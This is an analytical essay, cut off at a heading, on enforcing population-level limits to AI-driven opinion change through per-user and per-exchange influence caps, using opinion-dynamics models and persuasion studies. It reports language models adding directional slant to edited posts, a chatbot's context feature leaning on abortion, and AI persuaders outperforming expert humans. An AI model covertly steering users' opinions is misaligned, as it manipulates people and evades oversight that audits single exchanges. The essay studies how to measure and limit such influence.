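# Enforcing a limit on mass opinion change through influence budgets for single users and exchanges

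## From a limit on society to limits on single conversations

An influence budget limits how much an AI system may change one user's opinion, either overall or in a single conversation. It is derived from a larger limit on how much the system may change the opinions of a whole population. Such budgets matter for systems that talk to very many people, because these systems can shift a population's opinions through changes too small to notice in any one person.

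Suppose ten million people each ask the same assistant about nuclear power once. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 (firmly against new power stations) and 1 (firmly in favour). The assistant's answers are accurate but slightly favourable in tone, and each user's opinion rises by 0.01. If opinions were spread evenly along the scale beforehand, about 100,000 people cross the midpoint from against to in favour, enough to decide a close referendum. An auditor who read any one of the transcripts would probably find nothing wrong with it.

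Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, consider a similar setting, in which people on a social network let a large language model polish their posts before publishing them. The researchers gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the meaning. For all but a few pairings of model and topic, the rewritten posts leaned measurably to one side compared with the originals, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. The signed average of such leans over many exchanges is a directional bias.

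A population bound is a limit on how far a chosen measure of a whole population's opinions may move because of an AI system. In the nuclear example, if the measure is the average opinion and the bound is 0.005, the assistant has moved the average twice as far as the bound permits, even before its users start talking to one another. The bound applies to the gap between the opinions people hold and the baseline, meaning the opinions the population would have held without the AI system's influence. It does not cover changes in opinion with other causes, such as a reactor failure or a rise in electricity bills.

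An exchange is one interaction between a user and an AI system, such as a conversation, an edited post or a recommendation. A nudge is the change that one exchange causes in a person's opinion, or in an opinion they express or perceive. The influence budget limits how much influence one exchange may have, or how much the system may have on one user. The cap is the number in that budget, for example 0.0001 per exchange on the scale above. Caps are practical because the provider (the company or body that operates the AI system) can test its own exchanges, whereas nobody can measure a shift in a nation's opinion from a transcript.

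*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a similar limit for a single person. It treats AI alignment as a problem of controlling how human preferences develop over time, and one of its constraints, "Bounded Influence", sets a cumulative budget for the shift in a person's preferences and a maximum shift at any one step. Deriving a population bound from this requires a further argument about how the many small limits add up.

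### Promises about parts

Engineers call this kind of argument composition. It derives a guarantee about a whole from guarantees about its parts and assumptions about how they interact. For example, suppose a household circuit has a 16-amp breaker and eight appliances, and the maker of each appliance promises that it draws at most 2 amps as long as the supply stays between 220 and 240 volts. Together the appliances draw at most 16 amps, so the breaker holds, and nobody has to test them in every combination. But if one appliance pulls the voltage below 220, a motor elsewhere on the circuit may draw more than 2 amps without its maker having broken any promise.

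The formal version is the assume-guarantee contract. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about the environment and G is what the component guarantees. A component fulfils the contract if G holds in every environment that satisfies A, and the contract requires nothing of it in other environments. Composing two contracts gives the specification of the system formed by connecting the two components. One contract refines another if it is at least as strict, so any component that fulfils the first also fulfils the second.

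Another operation, the quotient, is very close to what an influence budget requires. The designer specifies the whole system and the part that already exists, then computes the specification for the missing part. Here, the specification for the whole system is the population bound. The existing part is society, including the ways people persuade and imitate one another. The missing part is the AI system, and its specification is what it must guarantee in each exchange.

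Parts that are each safe can be unsafe together, so the safety of the whole has to be proved. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for capabilities: two AI agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it together when it depends on a combination of abilities split between them. Circular dependence is also a problem for the method. Incer and colleagues' software will not compose two components if each one's output drives the other's input and the assumptions of both depend on those inputs. People who argue with one another affect each other in a similar way, so a guarantee about a population needs to account for how opinions spread between them.

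### Opinions as numbers, the network as a table

Mathematical models of opinion change make two simplifications. An opinion on one issue becomes a number, and a social network becomes a table of weights, usually written W, in which the entry w_ij is the weight that person i gives to the opinion of person j. Each row adds up to 1, as if everyone had a fixed amount of attention to hand out. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, give this small example:

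| | Weight on person 1 | Weight on person 2 | Weight on person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Persons 1 and 3 never hear each other directly, but both hear person 2.

The oldest model of this family is repeated averaging. At every step each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included:

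x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at step t. The social psychologist French introduced a special case to study power in groups, and DeGroot developed the general form, now usually named after him, to pool the probability estimates of several experts. Suppose the three people in the table start at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. After one round their opinions are 0.55, 0.43 and 0.20, after two they are 0.49, 0.39 and 0.32, and eventually all three converge to 0.4. The group always reaches consensus if everyone gives some weight to their own current view and at least one person influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

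The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and in this network the weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. French called such a weight social power. Raising person 2's starting opinion by 0.07 therefore raises the consensus by 0.03, while raising person 1's by the same amount raises it by 0.02.

Real populations do not usually end in unanimity. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from the 1990s, allows for lasting disagreement by giving each person an innate opinion, which they keep returning to whatever others say. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, describe it as the view a person would hold in a social vacuum, shaped by background and circumstances. The rule for updating opinions is

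x(t+1) = Λs + (I − Λ)W x(t)

where s is the list of innate opinions, I is the identity matrix (the table that leaves a list unchanged), and Λ is a table with each person's stubbornness on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Stubbornness, written λ and lying between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to their innate opinion at each update; the rest, 1 − λ, goes to what they hear. With λ = 0 for everyone the rule turns back into DeGroot's. (Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ the other way round, for susceptibility to others, so formulas from different texts need some care.) According to their tutorial, experiments have supported the model for small and medium-sized groups, which is more than most models of opinion formation can claim. It is still a long way from a group around a table to ten million users.

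An example with two people shows how this works. Ann's innate opinion is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8. Each has stubbornness 0.5 and listens only to the other. In the first round, Ann moves to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and Ben also moves to 0.5 by the same calculation. In the second round, both move back towards their innate opinions, to 0.35 and 0.65. The swings get smaller, and the opinions settle at 0.4 and 0.6. The general formula for the resting point is (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹Λs, which *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives in the same form with different letters. For this pair, each final opinion is two thirds the person's own innate opinion plus one third the other's.

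Suppose an AI system now rewrites Ben's posts so that Ann always reads them as 0.03 more favourable than Ben intended, and leaves Ann's posts alone. Ann settles at 0.42 instead of 0.40. Ben settles at 0.61 instead of 0.60, even though the posts he reads are unedited, because Ann's changed opinion influences his. The baseline is 0.40 and 0.60, where the two would settle without the AI system, rather than their innate opinions, because Ann and Ben would have influenced each other anyway. Tsirtsis and colleagues define their baseline in the same way, and also place the AI system between the opinion one person holds and the opinion another perceives.

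Ben's 0.01 would not show up in any inspection of his own exchanges. A population bound has to cover effects like this, and it does so through the gain, the factor by which the final population effect exceeds the nudges put in. In simulations on a real Twitter network, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias.

### Why an imperceptible nudge may need a rule

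A provider could object that a nudge of 0.0001 does nothing to anybody, so there is nothing to regulate. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known answer to this kind of argument, which *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) restates and partly revises. In the ordinary case, each of a thousand torturers gives his own victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks, which are imperceptible individually but agonizing together. In the case of the "harmless torturers", each torturer presses a button that gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes a perceptible difference to anyone. Parfit held that the harmless torturers act just as wrongly as the ordinary ones.

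Parfit offered two explanations of why the harmless torturers act wrongly. If pain can get worse by an imperceptible amount, each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and so inflicts a great deal of suffering in total. If it cannot, the wrong lies in what the torturers do together. McMahan accepts neither explanation as it stands. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people whom no other Inflictor shocks. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a harmless torturer, but the outcome is a million people with a trivial annoyance and nobody in agony. McMahan judges this much less wrong. He thinks what matters most is whether someone knowingly contributes to a very great harm that particular people suffer, regardless of whether the rest of that harm comes from collaborators, strangers or insect bites.

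An AI system can be in any of these positions. An assistant that nudges the same user a thousand times resembles the ordinary torturer, and a budget for each user is the natural remedy. A thousand products from different companies that each nudge the same users once resemble the harmless torturers, and every company can say that its own share is negligible. The assistant in the nuclear example, which nudges ten million different people once each, looks at first like the Inflictors, since no single user's opinion has moved far. If McMahan's argument is right, the case for a rule cannot rest on adding up ten million tiny changes. It has to identify something large to which they all contribute, such as the result of a referendum, since everyone in the country lives with the same result.

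The analogy is loose in one respect, because pain is bad for the person who has it, while a change of opinion may leave someone better informed. Supporters of a population bound therefore need only hold that there is some limit to how far one system should move everyone in the same direction, and that exchanges which look innocent individually can together exceed it. They need not claim that each nudge does harm.

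### The argument in five premises

The case for enforcing a population bound through influence budgets can now be set out in full:

1. The population bound can be stated exactly.
2. The influence of one exchange can be measured and capped.
3. Caps on exchanges bound the total effect on one user.
4. Caps on users bound the effect on the population, because the gain is finite and known.
5. The caps can be divided and enforced at an acceptable cost.

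Therefore, if a provider keeps each exchange within its cap, the population stays within the bound, and a regulator can enforce the bound by enforcing the caps.

In the simplest version the arithmetic is short. Let B be the population bound on the average opinion, g the gain, u the cap for each user over a year, c the cap for each exchange, and n the largest number of exchanges on the topic that any user has in that year. If nudges to one person simply add up, the caps have to satisfy

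n × c ≤ u and g × u ≤ B

If B = 0.005 and we assume, for illustration, that the gain is 2 and that no user has more than 25 exchanges about nuclear power in a year, then u can be at most 0.0025 and c at most 0.0001. As with the engineers' quotient, the calculation starts with the population and works down to the single exchange. Keeping every exchange within c then guarantees that every user stays within u and the population stays within B.

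Premise 1 supplies B, and premise 2 is needed to tell whether an exchange has kept to c. Premise 3 justifies the step from c to u, which in this version is multiplication. Premise 4 justifies the step from u to B and rules out tipping points, where a little extra influence has a disproportionately large effect. If premise 5 alone were false, the inequalities would still hold and the caps would still protect the population wherever someone applied them, but a regulator could not rely on anyone to apply them.

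## What the population limit measures

Premise 1 requires an exact statement of the population bound. In the nuclear example, the bound applied to the average opinion, but a regulator might instead want to limit how far opinions drift apart, how much individual people change their minds, or an AI system's ability to decide a vote. A provider can respect one of these limits while breaking another.

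Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), and each votes for it if their rating is above 50. Without the AI system, their baseline ratings would be 20, 40, 48, 60 and 82. The table shows four ways a system might change them. The standard deviation measures the spread of the ratings. Average movement is the average distance between each person's rating and their baseline, in either direction.

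| Change | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Average movement | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 20, 40, 48, 60, 82 | 50 | 20.6 | 0 | Against |
| Everyone rises by 3 | 23, 43, 51, 63, 85 | 53 | 20.6 | 3 | In favour |
| Third person rises by 3, fifth falls by 3 | 20, 40, 51, 60, 79 | 50 | 19.7 | 1.2 | In favour |
| Second person falls by 10, fourth rises by 10 | 20, 30, 48, 70, 82 | 50 | 23.4 | 4 | Against |
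| First and fifth people swap ratings | 82, 40, 48, 60, 20 | 50 | 20.6 | 24.8 | Against |

The mean stays at 50 in the last three rows, although the changes there reverse a vote, widen the spread and swap two people's nearly opposite views. An anonymous survey would give exactly the same results before and after the swap.

### What a cap on each user guarantees

In the simplest case each person has one exchange and nobody talks to anyone else, so the gain is 1. Let x_i be person i's baseline opinion, y_i their opinion with the AI system, and u the cap, so that |y_i − x_i| ≤ u for everyone. The shift in the mean is the average of the individual shifts, and therefore

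|mean(y) − mean(x)| ≤ average of |y_i − x_i| ≤ u

The cap thus limits both the shift in the mean opinion and the average movement to u. The standard deviation also changes by at most u, and it changes most when the population is split into two equal camps and the system pushes them directly apart. The median, which is the opinion of the middle person when everyone is lined up by opinion, also moves by at most u.

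The guarantee limits the increase in spread in points, but debates about polarization often use ratios. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it can rise to at most 21 under a cap of one point, which raises the variance (its square) by about 10%. If people nearly agree and the standard deviation is only half a point, it can triple under the same cap, which raises the variance ninefold. A rule that polarization may not double is therefore much stricter, in points, for a population near consensus than for a divided one.

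### Polarization with an unchanged mean

Chitra and Musco built a model in which polarization rises sharply while the mean opinion stays the same. They added a "network administrator" to the Friedkin-Johnsen model to represent the operator of a social network, who decides how much each pair of users sees of each other. The administrator isn't trying to polarize anyone and only wants to keep users engaged by showing them content they agree with.

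Opinions in this model run from −1 to 1, and links are symmetric, so Ann gives Ben's opinion the same weight as he gives hers. In each round, opinions first settle at their resting point for the current network. The administrator then changes the link weights to minimize disagreement, which is the sum, over all linked pairs, of the link's weight times the squared difference between the two opinions. The rounds repeat until nothing changes.

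Without constraints, the administrator would delete every link, since a network with no links has no disagreement. Chitra and Musco therefore hold the total weight of each user's links fixed, so that nobody spends less time on the network. They also limit the overall size of the changes. The square root of the sum of the squared changes must stay below a fraction ε of the same quantity for the original weights.

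The experiments used two real networks, one of 548 Twitter users debating the 2013 Delhi assembly election and one of 556 Reddit users who posted in its politics forum. Polarization here is the sum of squared distances from the mean opinion. When the administrator changed 40% of the total edge weight (the combined weight of all links), polarization rose more than 40-fold. At ε = 0.5 it rose about 700-fold on Reddit and about 60-fold on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose for every ε below 0.7, so the administrator failed in its aim of reducing it.

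The mean never changes, for a simple reason. At the resting point, each person's opinion z_i and innate opinion s_i satisfy

z_i + Σ_j w_ij (z_i − z_j) = s_i

When we add this up over everyone, each link contributes two terms with opposite signs, which cancel. The opinions therefore have the same total as the innate opinions, whatever weights the administrator chooses. An operator in this position could multiply polarization by 700 and still comply with any bound on the mean. This depends on the links being symmetric. Where some people have far more followers than others, changing who follows whom can move the mean too.

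To find out why small changes had such large effects, Chitra and Musco turned to synthetic graphs. Their theoretical analysis uses the stochastic block model, which generates random networks with two communities of n people each and makes links within a community more likely than links between them. Everyone in one community has an innate opinion of 1 and everyone in the other −1. If each person has on average k links to the other community, polarization is about

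2n / (2k + 1)²

Chitra and Musco prove that for large networks this formula holds, up to constant factors, with a probability of at least 97%. The formula does not include links within a community. A few links across the divide are enough to bring the two sides close together, and removing some of those links drives them apart again. They call this state "fragile consensus".

Suppose each person has 40 links, 10 of them to the other community. Opinions settle at about 0.05 and −0.05, very close to agreement. If the administrator then replaces nine of those ten links with links inside the person's own community, opinions settle at 0.33 and −0.33, and polarization is 49 times higher. On a 0–100 scale, each person has moved 14 points from their baseline. The new links directly cause only about one point of this movement, because the two communities still hold nearly the same opinions when the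 links change. The other 13 points come from people influencing one another as the communities drift apart, and a provider who counted only the direct effect would miss them. The gain therefore has to be calculated separately for each measure. Here it is zero for the mean and about 14 for individual movement.

The 700-fold figure needs some caution. Polarization in this model cannot exceed the number of users, so a 700-fold rise is possible only if the standard deviation started below 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Reddit users were so close to consensus that even a small increase in polarization would give a large ratio. Chitra and Musco also had no direct data on innate opinions, so they estimated expressed opinions from the sentiment of posts and ran the model backwards, which they say gives only a rough estimate. The average Reddit user has about 32 links. If each link has a weight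 of 1, a user whose posts score 0.03 above the neighbours' average gets an estimated innate opinion nearly one point above their expressed opinion, or about half the scale. Noise in the sentiment scores could therefore account for part of the hidden division that the administrator brings out.

Their remedy is more encouraging. They added a penalty to the administrator's objective equal to 0.2 times the sum of the squared link weights. Large weights add disproportionately to this penalty, so the administrator makes small changes to many links instead of large changes to a few. Polarization then rose by at most 4% on both networks, whatever the value of ε, and disagreement by at most 5%. A rule of this kind may suit a regulator concerned with the spread of opinions better than a cap on how far the system moves each user. It applies to link weights, which the operator directly controls, and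 an auditor could check it without measuring anyone's opinion.

The regulator still has to decide what spread means. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* that research on the subject suffers from inconsistent definitions. They describe polarization as a separation into distinct, often opposing camps with little middle ground, which differs from high variance. Opinions spread evenly between 0 and 100 have a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and two equal camps at 21 and 79, with nobody in between, have almost exactly the same. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) argues for measures of how far opinions cluster into groups. In the repeated-averaging model, variance falls over time, but these group measures can move in either direction. A cap on each user gives some protection here too, since turning the even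 spread into the two camps requires moving opinions by about 13 points on average.

### Movement that surveys miss

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, studied a case in which individuals change a great deal while the population looks the same. In their model each user interacts only with a recommendation system, and the user's opinion follows the rule

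x(t+1) = λx(0) + βx(t) + (1 − λ − β)v(t)

where x(0) is the user's initial opinion, λ their stubbornness, β the weight they give to their current opinion, and v(t) the position of the item that the system recommends. The system cannot observe opinions. It receives only a reward, such as a click, which is larger the closer the item is to the user's opinion.

Their central example uses normal distributions (bell curves). Initial opinions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, and so do the available recommendations. The system picks one item at random for each user and keeps recommending it. With h = λ/(1 − β), a user's opinion settles at

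h·x(0) + (1 − h)·v

The final distribution has a standard deviation of σ√(h² + (1 − h)²), and an individual's expected squared movement is 2(1 − h)²σ². As stubbornness approaches zero, so does h. The final distribution is then the same as the initial one, but individuals still move, as if everyone had traded opinions with a random stranger. Their expected squared movement is 2σ², so if σ is 20 points, people typically move by about 28 points.

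The example depends on low stubbornness. With h = 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 20 points to 14, which a decent survey would detect. In simulations where the system regularly tried new items, Lanzetti and colleagues found the same mismatch between individual and population changes at low stubbornness, and it faded as stubbornness rose. The example also needs recommendations with the same distribution as the population's opinions, which a real provider would match only by accident. It therefore shows that a survey can miss large individual changes, but not that this is common.

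Lanzetti and colleagues measure change in the population by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that could turn one distribution into another. A regulator can estimate that minimum from two anonymous surveys, but not the actual movement, which may be much larger. To estimate the actual movement, the regulator would have to question the same people repeatedly and compare them with similar people who did not use the system. A bound on average movement is therefore harder to audit than a bound on the mean. A cap on each user also fits this bound most closely. If nobody may move more than one point from their baseline, the 28-point reshuffle cannot happen.

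### Turning a vote

In a hypothetical election, 10 million voters have attitudes on a 0–100 scale. Those above 50 vote for party Y and the rest for party X. X leads by 20,000 votes, 5,010,000 to 4,990,000. Near the dividing line, each point of the scale contains 1.5% of the voters, or 150,000 people. If an assistant nudges everyone one point towards Y, about 150,000 people cross the line and Y wins by 280,000 votes. Y needs only 10,001 switches to win, because each one takes a vote from X and gives one to Y. Nudging everyone by 0.07 points would be enough to produce them.

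The yearly cap in the nuclear example was 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a quarter of a point here. Nudges of that size would move 37,500 people across the line, nearly four times as many as Y needs, even if voters never spoke to each other. A system that happened to influence only voters just short of the line could move enough of them with almost no effect on the mean. Moving 10,001 voters across the line by a point each would raise the mean by a thousandth of a point.

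Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, start from the same margin. Surveys put two parties at 50.1% and 49.9%, and someone wants to reverse the order. They track the median opinion, which shows which side of the line the majority is on. In real networks, the median can be far from the mean. Among 3,902 people who posted about Baltimore, they calculated a mean of 0.51 and a median of 0.85; among 1,610 who posted about a beef ban, the mean was 0.49 and the median 0.09. They had coded each person as entirely for or entirely against, so the resulting opinions fall into two camps. In a population like that, a small nudge to everyone changes few votes, because few people are near the line. Ristache and colleagues instead reversed majorities by making a small percentage of carefully chosen people either completely stubborn or completely open to influence. A cap on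 each user protects better against large changes to a few people than against tiny changes to everyone.

The condition for a safe election is easy to write down. Let N be the number of voters, f the share of them per point near the line, M the margin in votes and u the cap. If nobody influences anyone else, the result stands as long as

N × f × u < M / 2

The cap has to be below 0.067 points if the margin is 20,000 votes, and could be ten times as high if the margin is 200,000. In a tie, no cap above zero is low enough. Regulators have to set the cap long before anyone knows the margin, so they cannot promise that an AI system will never change a result.

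They can make a weaker promise by bounding either the share of voters who cross the line, which is at most f × u regardless of the margin, or the probability of changing a result. Suppose that, when the regulator sets the cap, every margin from a 20-point lead for X to a 20-point lead for Y seems equally likely. A cap of 0.1 points lets the system move at most 0.15% of voters across the line, which changes the margin by up to 0.3 points. The chance that this changes the winner is at most 0.3 in 40, or 0.75%. Whether that chance is acceptable is a political question.

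Networks make votes easier to turn. *Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used the Reddit and Twitter networks from Chitra and Musco's study, but made them directed, so that one person can follow another without being followed back. It left everyone's innate opinion and stubbornness unchanged and only added new follows, as a "people you may know" feature might. The majority changed sides after 5% more links were added on Reddit and 27% more on Twitter, or about 1.6 and 3.6 new follows per user. On Twitter, only about a quarter of users had started out on the side that ended up with the majority. A real platform would need more links, because Reddit started close to the majority threshold and the calculation assumes that users accept every suggested follow and that the operator knows everyone's opinion. None of these changes involves an argument or a slanted sentence,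 so a provider that measured influence only in the text its system writes would not detect them.

### Where the caps are stricter than they need to be

If a regulator cares only about the mean, caps on the size of each nudge forbid many harmless nudges. Suppose an assistant moves each of 10 million users by one point, up or down with equal probability and independently of the others. The mean will typically shift by only about 0.0003 points, because the nudges almost entirely cancel. Limiting directional bias would protect the mean here, even if individual nudges were as large as users liked. But the average movement is still a full point, so a regulator who wants to protect individuals from being moved cannot relax the cap this way.

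Caps are also stricter than a limit on the mean requires when only part of the population uses the system. If one person in ten uses it and nobody passes the influence on, the mean moves by at most a tenth of the cap, so the cap could be ten times as high and still meet the limit. The same adjustment works for a limit on average movement, but the higher cap gives individual users less protection. The cap can be raised much less when the limit is meant to protect a close vote, since the users may happen to be the undecided voters.

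For votes, the cap is strict mostly where it doesn't need to be. A one-point nudge cannot change the vote of someone at 10 or 90, but the 0.067-point cap that the close election requires would also apply to them. A provider could in principle apply the cap only to people near the line, but it would first have to identify them, and someone trying to steer the election would want that list of persuadable voters.

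A cap on total movement also counts changes that users ask for. Someone at 70 who asks an assistant for the best case against their view, finds it convincing and drops to 50 has moved 20 points, which is 80 times the yearly cap in the nuclear example. If others move just as far the opposite way for equally good reasons, the mean does not change. A regulator who measures average movement therefore has to decide whether such changes belong in the baseline or in the budget.

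## Measuring the influence of one exchange

Premise 2 is that someone can measure how much one exchange influences a user and keep that amount under a cap. That influence is the difference between the opinion a user holds after, for example, asking the assistant about nuclear power and the opinion they would have held at that moment if they had not asked. Nobody can observe both opinions, so researchers use substitutes. They run randomized trials and compare average opinions, score the slant of the text an AI system produces, or measure how far the content a user sees departs from some reference content.

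### Attitude change in randomized trials

In a randomized trial, people are randomly assigned to talk to the AI system or not. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so the difference between their mean opinions afterwards estimates the average nudge from talking to the system. The estimate is measured in points on an opinion scale, the same unit as a population bound on the mean.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials of this kind with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for one of 707 positions. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, conversations with GPT-4.5 moved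 opinion by 10.5 points and those with Grok-3 by 9.1. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9.

Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in influence by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although they were probably the same size and differed only in their later training. Using 100 times more computing power to train a model would add an estimated 3.2 points, while tailoring the arguments to the individual user added only 0.4. A provider therefore can't rely on an earlier measurement of its system's influence after an update.

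*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about ten UK policies. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had spent about eight hours preparing, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7. The AI systems averaged 13.9. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and an AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

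The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

These effects are far larger than the caps in the nuclear example. A cap of 0.0001 on a 0-to-1 scale is 0.01 points out of 100, so one conversation moved people by about 1,400 times the cap. If all 37 claims contributed equally, each would have moved people by nearly 0.4 points, almost 40 times the cap.

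Both teams tested models instructed to persuade. An assistant that only answers questions probably changes people's opinions less, and a regulator would need to measure this ordinary influence. The figures also describe opinions straight after the conversation, and much of the change fades within months.

A trial also yields only an average, so nudges in opposite directions cancel out. A greater spread of opinions might reveal that some users had moved, but nobody could tell which ones or whether any had exceeded a cap.

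### From paid participants to the public

Researchers pay participants to have the conversation, but outside a study an argument can only change the opinions of people it reaches. If nobody passes the influence on, the shift in a population's mean opinion is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on those people. An effect of 0.1 points that reaches half the population therefore shifts the mean by 0.05 points, five times as much as a 10-point effect that reaches one person in a thousand (0.01 points).

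Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) worked through this calculation for political campaigns in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In one of their trials, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. It raised support by about 13 percentage points, as did a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. They based their projections on the roughly five points that remained at a later survey.

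The researchers then advertised the chatbot on Meta's platforms, offering $1 to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. The cost per persuaded voter was $48 to $74, depending on how people were recruited to talk to a chatbot, compared with $100 for video advertising.

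The cost comparison is shaky because Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would be only 1% as effective in real life as in the trial but applied no discount to the chatbot. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. With the median estimate of 14%, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

The obstacle they identify hardly applies to the provider of a popular assistant, because its users start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A provider can therefore have a much larger effect on a population than a campaign with a more persuasive chatbot, and a test of persuasiveness alone would not reveal this.

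### How many people a small cap requires

A trial can detect a 10-point effect with a modest number of people, but the number rises steeply as the effect shrinks. For two groups of equal size, a simple trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people in each group, where δ is the nudge and σ is the standard deviation of opinions. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a nudge that exists. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers can reduce the numbers by also asking people for their opinions beforehand, and the last column shows the effect of doing so if opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.9.

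| Nudge (points out of 100) | People per group | People per group, using earlier opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 19 |
| 1 | 9,800 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 980,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.01 | 98 million | 19 million |

The bottom row corresponds to the cap in the nuclear example, where the assistant had ten million users. Even if the provider enrolled all of them, five million in each group, the smallest nudge it could reliably detect would be 0.04 points, or 0.02 if it also used their earlier opinions.

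The provider also can't show that a nudge is below the cap just by failing to detect it. Suppose the cap is 0.1 points and the assistant's true influence is 0.05. To show that the assistant complies, the provider has to distinguish 0.05 from 0.1, which takes about 3.1 million people per group in the simple design.

Premise 2 is therefore false for caps this small if it is read as a claim about trials of single exchanges. A yearly cap on each user is easier to test. The yearly cap in the nuclear example was 0.25 points, and a trial could detect an average effect of that size with about 157,000 people per group, or 30,000 if it also used people's earlier opinions. The provider would have to keep one group away from the assistant for a year, and some of those people would no doubt use a competitor's instead. But a regulator could learn the average yearly effect this way without working out what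 each exchange had contributed.

### Slant in the output

Testing text costs much less than testing people. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the slant that language models add to social media posts by scoring each post before and after editing. For each topic, they built five classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Each classifier converts a post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this list with the averages for posts known to be in favour and posts known to be against. It gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the post is in favour. The post's score is an average of the five results, weighted towards the more accurate classifiers. The slant is the score after editing minus the score before.

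For feminism, they used 400 Twitter posts, half in favour and half against. They asked each model to improve each post, using three differently worded requests, and collected five rewrites per request, for up to 6,000 rewrites per model. They excluded rewrites that switched sides, because a user would be unlikely to publish them, but including them made little difference. Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts in favour of every topic in this set except atheism.

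A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of the slant it adds when editing posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41 across models and topics. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

The scores reflect how confidently a classifier places a post on one side, which is not quite the same as how strongly the post argues. An edit that only tidies a vague post may make its stance easier to recognize. With equal numbers of posts on each side, this effect should largely cancel out in the average. But if polished prose resembles one side's posts more than the other's, the scores will show a slant that readers would not perceive.

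As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added political viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the slants changed as expected. For example, more conservative instructions weakened and eventually reversed the slant in favour of abortion. The scale therefore responds to political content, but this check can't show that its zero is in the right place. If a cap allows a slant of only 0.0001, a slight error in the zero point could decide whether a provider passes, and additional rewrites would not correct it.

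The slant of an edited post is itself a nudge, because it changes the opinion that readers perceive, but slant in a conversation only roughly predicts how far the user will move. In the 2026 persuasion trials, an AI limited to human-length messages argued for the same positions as the unrestricted AI but moved people by about four points less. A provider could run a large trial to estimate how slant and the number of claims translate into opinion change, and then monitor only the text. To enforce a 0.01-point cap this way, however, the provider would have to assume that the relationship it found for effects of several points also holds for effects hundreds of times smaller.

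Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the language model Grok supplies context for other people's posts. Using X's published implementation, they asked Grok to explain human-written posts about abortion. The context it supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. Someone who checked the explanations one at a time could easily miss this bias, since it is a difference between two rates. The researchers traced it to a single guideline in the instructions that X gives Grok. A provider can change such a guideline without retraining the model, so the measurement is useful to a regulator even without converting it into opinion points.

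### Distance from a reference feed

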